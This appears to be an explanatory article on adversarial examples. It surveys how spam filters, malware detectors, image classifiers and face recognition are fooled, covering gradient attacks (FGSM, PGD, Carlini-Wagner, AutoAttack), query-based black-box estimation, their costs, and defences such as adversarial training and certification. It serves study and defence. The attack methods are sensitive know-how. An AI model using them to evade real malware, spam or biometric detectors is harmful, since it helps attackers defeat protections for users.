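# Fooling machine-learning classifiers with adversarial inputs, and the effort it takes against one model or several

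## What does it mean to spoof a classifier, and how is the attacker's effort measured?

A classifier is a learned function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and an image model gives a photograph one label from a set of ten or a thousand. An adversarial input is designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It is usually an ordinary input with an added change, called a perturbation. Security researchers also call using such inputs evasion, and the usual term is spoofing when the input is a physical object, such as a fake finger on a fingerprint reader.

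Researchers have found adversarial inputs for nearly every kind of classifier they have examined, so the open question is mostly how much effort it takes to find them. That effort depends heavily on what the attacker can learn about the model. It may also depend on how many models the same input has to fool, which is why some defenders run several side by side.

### Scores, margins and gradients

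The simplest spam filters give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. Suppose a toy filter has four words, "mortgage" (1.5), "free" (1.0), "meeting" (−0.8) and "attached" (−1.0), and a threshold of 0.9. A message containing "mortgage" and "free" totals 2.5, so the filter blocks it. The message's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold, is 1.6. If the spammer adds "meeting", the margin falls to 0.8. If the spammer also adds "attached", the total drops to 0.7 and the message gets through. It has crossed the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the classifier's answer switches.

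A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A neural network computes its scores through many layers of arithmetic instead of one sum, so its boundary bends, but the same terms apply.

The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and training adjusts the weights to make it small. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. If the toy filter turns a margin m into a probability of spam using 1/(1 + e^−m), the original message has a loss of 0.18 and the doctored one 0.80. The attacker wants to increase the loss and can use the gradient to do it, because the gradient gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the loss (or the score) changes when that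 feature changes slightly.

For a weighted sum, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, which is the same everywhere, so the attacker's best move never changes. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes this in an attack on a detector that counted keywords to find malicious PDF files. Against a linear model, the attack raised the count of one keyword until it hit its cap, then moved on to the next. In a neural network, the gradient changes from place to place, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The gradient can also be close to zero over wide regions. On the neural networks in the same test, plain descent stopped after a few steps for most files. The attack did much better once the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones.

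### How large a change is

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker changes them from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0, so the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04. If all three pixels change by 0.04, the L-infinity norm is still 0.04, but the L2 norm rises to 0.069. The gap widens as the image gets larger. On a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, changing every pixel by 0.04 gives an L2 norm of 1.12. A third norm, L1, is the sum of the absolute changes. For a file described by keyword counts, this is the number of keywords added.

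The perturbation budget is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within that budget, so the figure means little without the norm and the budget. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recommends plotting accuracy against a growing budget, because the model that does better on unmodified inputs may lose accuracy sharply at a smaller budget.

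Researchers have posed the attacker's problem in two ways. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest perturbation r, in the L2 norm, that makes the classifier give x + r a chosen label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Biggio and colleagues instead set a limit on the size of the perturbation and pushed the score as far to the wrong side as that limit allowed, because a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold a little. Biggio and Roli later wrote that the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial inputs should be minimally perturbed. The smallest perturbation is still a good measure of how sensitive a model is.

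### What counts as success

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class; a targeted attack must produce one chosen class. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where C is the classifier and y the true class, the attacker needs C(x_adv) ≠ y in the untargeted case and C(x_adv) = y* in the targeted one, y* being the class the attacker wants. The untargeted goal is the easier of the two, because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. With only two classes they coincide. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on particular samples or users, and speak of error-specific and error-generic attacks.)

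Attacks also differ in whether the input has to resemble an original. In most image research, the adversarial photograph must stay so close to the original that a person sees no difference. A spam message only has to get past the filter and still sell the product, so it can carry fifty out-of-place words at the bottom. An attacker altering a PDF can only raise keyword counts, because adding objects is easy but deleting them tends to corrupt the file. Even so, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to fool the linear detector. A false fingerprint doesn't need to resemble an original image, since the fingerprint reader only has to accept it.

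*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of an attacker bound by those rules. The rule that changes to an input must have a small norm is convenient because the norm is easy to compute, but it poorly describes spammers and people who make fake fingers to fool fingerprint scanners.

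### What the attacker can see

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treated it as part of the defence itself, because a claim of robustness without one is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The attacker's knowledge affects the effort required more than their goals or capabilities do.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients and prepare the attack without contacting the target. Few real attackers have this access, but Biggio and Roli defend the assumption as a worst case that bounds the damage less informed attackers could do.

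An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see only the outputs, and each input submitted and answered is a query. If the output includes scores, every query shows whether a change helped and by how much. If the output is only a label, most changes don't alter it, so the attacker learns very little except close to the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), got around this by starting with one legitimate message and one spam message, then changing the legitimate one towards the spam a word at a time until the filter's label flipped. This gave them two messages that differed by a single word but were on opposite sides of the boundary. They could then add any dictionary word to the barely blocked message and learn from one query whether that word was enough to get it past the filter. Label-only output is common in practice. *Learning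 to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observed that virtually any model can produce a score, but deployed malware detectors often reduce it to a verdict.

An attacker who has no contact with the target model can only practise on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and hope for transfer. An adversarial input transfers when it fools a model it was not built for. Even this attacker can safely assume some things about the target, such as that the makers of an animal classifier trained it on pictures of animals.

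Authors use different names for these attacks. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls attacks by query "gray-box" and keeps "black-box" for attacks made without any contact with the model, so a "black-box" success rate can refer to attacks made with or without queries.

An attacker may also know about the defences around the model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. If the defence is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one decision, the attacker may know all, some or none of those models.

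### From spam to neural networks

Early work came out of spam filtering. At a conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, author of the filter POPFile, described sending himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he then trained a second, "evil" filter on the messages that got through, to find the best words to add. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), padded one short spam with common English words. With 100 words added, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate, while a second filter, CRM114, passed none at any length they tried. In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the filter and the spammer as players in a game, each with costs, and assumed the spammer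 had full knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in 2005, and in a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, they began a theory of how many queries evasion requires.

All these filters were linear or nearly so, and for some years it seemed possible that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy fooled a nonlinear PDF detector on only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli explained the low rate by saying that the attack suited linear models and was too simple for a nonlinear one. A gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues published, also in 2013, evaded both linear and nonlinear models, including neural networks.

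Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon in 2013 while trying to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to the object or the background. Instead, for every image they tried, they found an almost invisible change that worked. Such perturbations are hard to produce by chance. On a small digit network, deliberately constructed perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) made every answer wrong, whereas random noise five times as strong made 5% of them wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case.

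### The units of effort

Researchers and testers count the attacker's effort in several units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | Distance from the original, in a stated norm | The work of finding the perturbation; whether anyone would notice it |
| Gradient computations | Times the attacker differentiates a model | How the attacker got the weights; the cost of each computation, which grows with the model |
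| Queries | Inputs that the target answers | The price of each answer; work done offline |
| Queries that raise an alarm | Attempts that the defender can notice | Any number of quiet queries; whether anyone acts on the alarm |
| Expert hours | Skilled people's time | How cheaply others can repeat the attack afterwards |
| Money | Total spending | Whether access or skill, rather than cash, was the obstacle |
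| Physical materials | Silicone, prints, masks and the like | Design work and failed copies |

Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam past a filter, and how much querying the filter reduces that number. For a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight independently, based on its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail, the spammer needed 112 words with no queries, 59 after about 3,100 queries and 29 after about 62,000. For a maximum entropy filter, which fits all the weights jointly, the spammer needed 149 words with no queries, 20 after about 4,300 and 9 after about 69,000. Which filter is more robust therefore depends on the spammer's level of access, since the maximum entropy filter was harder to fool without queries but easier with them. It had a few words with very large negative weights, and queries were a good way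 to find them.

Whether 62,000 queries is a lot depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. An attacker can also replace queries with a web search. A member of a Python mailing list remarked that Graham-Cumming could have skipped his 10,000 emails by taking words from his own public posts. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this, and that about 40% of the uncommon words found near his email address were "pure ham", meaning the filter classed them as wholly legitimate. He wrote that the method was less effective but practical.

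The size of a change can be measured in different units, and the choice of unit affects how many attacks succeed. Dalvi and colleagues limited their simulated spammer to 20 units of change per message. Before any attack, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. It missed all 481 when a unit was one added word, 477 when it was ten added characters, and 408 when it was the replacement of one word with a synonym.

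These measures of effort can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, because they describe different things. Perturbation size is a property of the finished input, while gradient computations and queries are properties of the search that found it. The perturbations built against Szegedy and colleagues' digit network have an L2 norm of about 1.6, and would have the same norm if the attacker had needed ten gradient computations or a million queries. A defence that doubles the smallest successful perturbation may therefore double the search, multiply it by a hundred or leave it unchanged, and the only way to find out is by experiment. A fingerprint reader that locks after five failures rules out a 3,000-query attack without changing how good a false finger has to be. Biometric testing laboratories do combine time, expertise and equipment into one effort rating, but someone must first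 decide how many points to give a week of work and how many to give a rare machine.

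## How cheaply can one model be fooled when its weights are known, and how far does robust training raise the price?

A classifier turns an input into an output. An attacker with white-box access works backwards from a chosen output to find an input that produces it. This is called an inverse problem. It usually has an enormous number of solutions, because a classifier gives the same answer across a whole region of inputs, so the attacker can add a condition, such as staying close to a particular photograph.

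The attacker searches with the same machinery that trained the network, but leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to change the input instead. Each gradient takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, write the untargeted problem as a maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + η, y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

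Here L is the loss, θ the weights, x the original input, y its true class, η the perturbation and ε the perturbation budget.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and classifies an input correctly with a margin of 1. An attacker moves every feature by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1. This reduces the margin to zero, and moving every feature slightly further makes the classifier give the wrong answer.

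Now suppose the attacker chooses the direction of each change by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions then cancel. A sum of n terms of size 0.0001 with random signs is typically about 0.0001 × √n, which is 0.01 for the 10,000 features here. The aligned change is therefore 100 times as effective as the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of features, so with a million features it would be 1,000.

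Repeated coin tossing doesn't help, because only one of the 2^10,000 possible patterns of signs moves the score down by the full 1. An attacker who knows the weights gets that pattern from a single gradient. (An attacker who doesn't must estimate the gradient from queries.)

In a linear model, a perturbation with L-infinity norm ε can change the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and one with L2 norm ε can change it by at most ε times the L2 norm of the weights. In the example, the absolute weights sum to 100 and their L2 norm is 1, so the boundary is 0.01 away in the L-infinity norm and 1 away in the L2 norm. If the features are typically around 1 in size, the input has an L2 norm of about 100, so the L2 distance to the boundary is about 1% of the input's norm.

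### The standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues treated a neural network as if it were linear near the input. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the full budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wanted class and subtracts the step, which makes that class more likely. On handwritten digits, the untargeted method fooled one network on 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of 63 to 69% for changes of up to 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Allowing changes sixteen times as large barely raised the error rate, because a gradient computed at the original image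 is a poor guide far from it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the update as

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the limit. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, a pixel that began at 100 and has reached 107 would go to 109 on a step of 2, and the projection puts it back at 108. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, and can restart from other points and keep any attempt that works. Durgule tested small networks on pictures of clothing with 20 steps and three restarts, or 60 gradient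 computations per image. The loss had levelled off before the twentieth step.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to looking for the smallest perturbation. The L2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( max_(i≠y*) Z_i(x + δ) − Z_y*(x + δ), −κ )

where δ is the perturbation, Z_i is the score of class i and y* is the wanted class. The ‖δ‖² part keeps the perturbation short. The rest measures how far the wanted class trails the leading one, and it stops falling once the wanted class leads by κ. Suppose the network gives an image a score of 5.0 for "dog" and 3.2 for "cat", and the attacker wants "cat". The gap is 1.8, and each step trades a smaller gap against a longer perturbation at a rate set by c. The attacker can't know the best c in advance, so they run the whole descent for several values and keep the shortest perturbation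 that works. Nine values with 1,000 steps each cost 9,000 gradient computations.

Carlini and Wagner used raw scores instead of probabilities because a very confident network gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss nearly vanishes, which leaves PGD little to follow. Defensive distillation had this effect, and its inventors believed it cut attack success to 0.5%. Khan and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

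Many other defences turned out to hide the gradient without moving the decision boundary very far. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and needs no tuning: two self-adjusting forms of PGD, a search for the smallest perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. They applied it to 49 published defences. According to Khan and colleagues, in all but one case robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

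The amount of computation AutoAttack needs depends on the model, because AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted between 183 and 7,566 forward and backward passes per image across 30 models and three norms.

| Attack | What it looks for | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A wrong answer after one full-sized step | 1 gradient computation |
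| PGD | The highest loss within the budget | 60 gradient computations (20 steps, three restarts) |
| Carlini-Wagner | The smallest perturbation that works | 9,000 gradient computations (nine values of c, 1,000 steps each) |
| AutoAttack | Any wrong answer within the budget | 183 to 7,566 forward and backward passes |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the first few dozen gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for a robustly trained network that classifies 86% of unmodified images correctly. FGSM lowers this to about 60%, PGD and a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack to 51–53%, and AutoAttack to just under 50%. Attacks that need more computation are rarely necessary against an undefended network, and researchers use them mainly to check that a defence's apparent success isn't due to a failed attack.

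### Why so few steps are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Their evidence was that FGSM, which assumes linearity, works on a wide variety of networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the linear explanation and described it as generally accepted.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's basic assumption directly. Many networks consist of a very large number of pieces, each exactly linear, and the pieces along a line between two inputs can be counted. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. Instead, they lay on different pieces, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions. The paper concludes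 that this falsifies the assumption. The result does rule out the strict version of the explanation, but FGSM only needs the score to keep falling, even if the slope changes from piece to piece.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) studies networks with random weights whose layers get narrower from input to output. It proves that for most such networks and most inputs x, there is an adversarial perturbation no longer than a constant times ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of features, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. The same square root appeared in the linear example. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to two-layer networks with more units than input features and proves that one step is enough.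 These proofs don't settle what happens after training, but they show that a network can be easy to fool even if it has learned nothing from data.

The square root suggests that larger inputs should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which changed the number of features but not the subject. They trained 192 networks, most of them with some defence, on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the network had to match to their generator. They then measured how much distortion, in mean squared error (the average of the squared changes), it took to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. On food, the most robust network at 400 pixels took about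 a sixth as much distortion to fool as the most robust one at 64 pixels. On the AI-generated images, it took less than a twentieth as much.

How much easier larger images make the attack depends on how the change is measured. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. On the food photographs, the typical change per value fell from 0.018 at the smallest size to 0.0075 at the largest, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But the L2 norm, which adds up the squared changes instead of averaging them, rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. In a linear model whose margin and L2 norm of weights stay the same, the L2 distance would not change and the mean squared error would fall 39-fold. The change per value therefore fell, as the linear argument predicts, but by less. For an attacker who wants the change to be invisible, the change per value is probably the more useful measure.

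In the same experiments, forcing a particular wrong answer took a larger perturbation than causing any wrong answer. On average over target classes, a targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one, so its perturbation was 1.5 to 2 times as long. For the hardest target class, it was up to 2.5 times as long. In most cases the ratio was smaller for larger images.

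Some theorists have argued that high dimension makes adversarial inputs unavoidable for any classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered inputs in a cube with sides of length 1, and a class to which the classifier gives less than half of the volume. In high dimensions, nearly all of such a region lies close to its edge. If the class's inputs spread smoothly through the cube, the chance that one of them is misclassified, or has an adversarial perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε, is at least

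1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of inputs.

Real images don't spread out like this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that holds all the images of a class. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of values per image grew. That makes U so large that the bound falls below zero and gives no information. The theorem therefore can't explain why larger images are easier to attack per pixel, even though it predicts that they are. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

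### Starting from nothing

An attacker whose image doesn't have to resemble an original can start the search from a blank or random image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) did this both by following the gradient of a class's score and by breeding images, which meant making random changes and keeping the images that scored higher. Breeding needs the scores but not the weights. Some of the results looked like television static and others like abstract patterns, and the networks identified them as digits or everyday objects, often with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class and bred new ones against the retrained network. Retraining made the ImageNet network noticeably harder to fool, but not the network trained on handwritten digits.

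This happens because a classifier learns only to separate the classes from each other. It still assigns a class to any region far from all the training images, and a point deep inside that region can score higher than any real example. A person would reject these images at once, so they are most useful against a system that nobody is watching.

Face recognition systems usually use a network to turn each face into a template, a list of a few hundred numbers, and accept a new photograph if its template is close enough to the stored one. An attacker who steals a template can try to build a face that matches it. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, trained a second network to turn templates back into faces, using photographs that they had run through the recognition system themselves. This takes access to the template-making network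 but not to its weights. With the threshold set so that the system wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, it accepted about 95% of the rebuilt faces when it compared them with the photograph behind the stolen template, and 58% when it compared them with a different photograph of the same person. The 58% figure better indicates whether a stolen template would get someone into another of the victim's accounts, since that account would hold a template from another photograph.

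### Adversarial training

The most effective practical defence is to train the network on attacks. Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so trainers approximate it with PGD. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current network, then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. Some trainers mix in unmodified images; Durgule gave the two kinds equal weight. With a 20-step attack, every update needs 20 extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly 20 times as much computation as usual. Once trained, the network needs no extra computation to classify images.

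In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, adversarial training made the perturbation needed to fool ResNet-50, a common image network, about five times as long on food photographs at 64 pixels and nearly six times as long at 400. On AI-generated images at 400 pixels, it was only twice as long. The attack still reached its 90% success rate, with a cap of 5,000 steps per image, which anyone with a graphics card could easily run.

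RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress at fixed budgets. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or eight brightness levels per colour value. In April 2026 it included these models:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues (published 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
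| Best model of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Top of the list (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

For 26 of every 100 images, the best model on the list is either already wrong or can be made wrong by changes of at most eight levels. An attacker who can choose the image can pick one of those.

On ImageNet, RobustBench uses half the budget, 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best model there at 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% without attack. The robust figure may be a few points too high, because the model uses MeanSparse, which damps small variations inside an already trained network, and AutoAttack seems to be less effective against it. On CIFAR-10, the leading MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaces the hard-to-differentiate part with a smooth substitute when computing gradients lowered that to 73.10%, and the model lost first place. RobustBench records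 a similar fall on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, from 44.78% to 42.25%. Reported robust accuracy is always an upper limit, because it only counts the attacks that someone has tried.

Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 budget were on average 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust on ImageNet were 13.1 points less accurate. Part of that gap exists because robustness researchers tend to use older network designs. Across all the robust models, accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. For a company that rarely meets an attacker, the extra errors may well do more harm than the attacks would.

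### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the classifier's prediction on a given input. It holds against every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet.

One way to prove that a classifier resists small perturbations is to bound how fast the network's output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Khan and colleagues consider a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier that labels the list. If the classifier gives the same answer for every list within a distance ε of the original, and the network is L-Lipschitz around the image, then the answer stays the same for every image within ε/L of the original. With ε = 2 and L = 4, for example, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the answer.

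Computing L exactly is intractable in general, even for two-layer networks, and safe estimates tend to be loose. Lowering L in training also has a limit, since the function with the smallest L gives every input the same output. Khan and colleagues encouraged a low L by adding random noise to the training images and penalising large changes in the output. On handwritten digits, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.20, at which the unconstrained models essentially collapsed. But a random sample can badly miss the direction in which the network changes fastest, as the linear example shows, so they call the result empirical and don't claim a certificate.

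Randomised smoothing does not require knowing L. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that if the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the most common answer, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.64. The defender has to classify many copies to be confident about p, so this method needs extra computation every time the model is used.

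An L2 certificate gives less protection when the attacker works in the L-infinity norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so a certificate for an L2 distance of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of only up to about 2.3/255.

Robustness can also be proven directly for the L-infinity budget, but with a large loss of accuracy. One model on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly. The top model on the list is far more accurate under every known attack, but it has no proof of robustness.

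### Does more computing power solve it?

The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). Their *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fitted curves to predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier record holders had used computing power inefficiently, and they beat the previous best with 20% less training computation. Their largest model trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50 million for the 2023 leaders, and improved robust accuracy by about three points.

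The researchers' accuracy curves flatten out near 90%, and getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computation. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% as well, because some of the perturbations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that estimate is right, 100% is the wrong target, and about 10 of the best model's 26 failures in every 100 images may be due to labels that no longer fit.

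On ImageNet, scale has helped more. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained networks with up to a billion parameters on about a billion images and reported 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, well above the best entry in Bunzel's list.

Progress has slowed since then. When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, its most recent model dated from 2024. The method in the 2026 paper on activation amplification adjusts the signals inside a network instead of enlarging it. It raised the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 5 points, but the models tested were all far smaller than the record holders. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the attack success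 rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. However, the attacks were random noise, masks, altered objects and changes of style, and none used gradients. A network can get much better at handling bad weather and blurred photographs and still be fooled by a deliberate change of a few brightness levels, as the 0% robust accuracy from ordinary training on CIFAR-10 illustrates.

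### Why one budget can misrank models

All of these rankings depend on the budget. Suppose two models classify the same four images correctly. The smallest perturbations that fool model A are 2, 3, 10 and 12 brightness levels, and those that fool model B are 5, 6, 7 and 9. With a budget of 4 levels, A has a robust accuracy of 50% and B has 100%. With a budget of 8, A still has 50% but B has 25%, so B would rank first on a leaderboard that used the smaller budget and A on one that used the larger.

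Scionis and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of real models changes with the perturbation budget. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models. In the L2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget changed. In the L-infinity norm, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. They found only one L-infinity case where two models swapped places solely at budgets above the standard one, so much of the reordering in that norm probably happens at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unmodified images matters more.

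Changing the norm makes a bigger difference. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in the L-infinity norm was 16th of 20 in the L2 norm and 14th in the L1 norm. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 66.5% at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, but 9.1% at an L1 budget of 12, which is enough to switch twelve colour values from fully off to fully on. It had been trained only against small changes spread over the whole image. A model trained against L1 attacks kept 52.0% at the same L1 budget and 35.5% at the same L-infinity budget.

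Scionis and colleagues propose finding the smallest successful perturbation for each image, plotting robust accuracy against every perturbation budget, and ranking models by the area under the curve. Their combination of attacks uses a fixed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. At the standard L-infinity budgets it did no better than AutoAttack, which suggests that the usual robust-accuracy figures at those budgets are close to the lowest that current gradient attacks can reach. In the L2 norm it found weaknesses that AutoAttack had missed, and one ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. The area under the curve averages over budgets that may not matter to a particular defender, and each norm has its own ranking, so someone choosing a model first has to decide what changes an attacker could plausibly make to the input.

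## How many queries does it take when the weights are hidden?

An attacker with black-box access can't compute a gradient directly, but they can measure one if the classifier returns scores. They query the classifier with one colour value raised slightly, then with it lowered by the same amount, and divide the difference in score by the difference between the two values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 colour values, so measuring the whole gradient takes 301,056 queries. An attacker who knows the weights gets the same numbers from a single gradient computation. Running PGD with 60 gradients measured this way would take about 18 million queries per image.

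According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), earlier methods needed on the order of millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier, whether they measured the gradient one value at a time or trained a copy of the target. This made them impractical against commercial services, which respond slowly and limit how often a customer can query them.

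### Estimating the gradient from scores

The first big saving came from changing all the values at once, in a random direction, and seeing how the score responds. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the estimate as

(1/m) · Σ [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] · uᵢ

where f is the probability of the leading class minus that of the runner-up, each uᵢ is a random direction, μ is a small step and m is the number of directions. A direction that changes f a lot gets a large weight in the sum, and one that barely changes it gets almost none. The estimate costs m + 1 queries, however large the image is.

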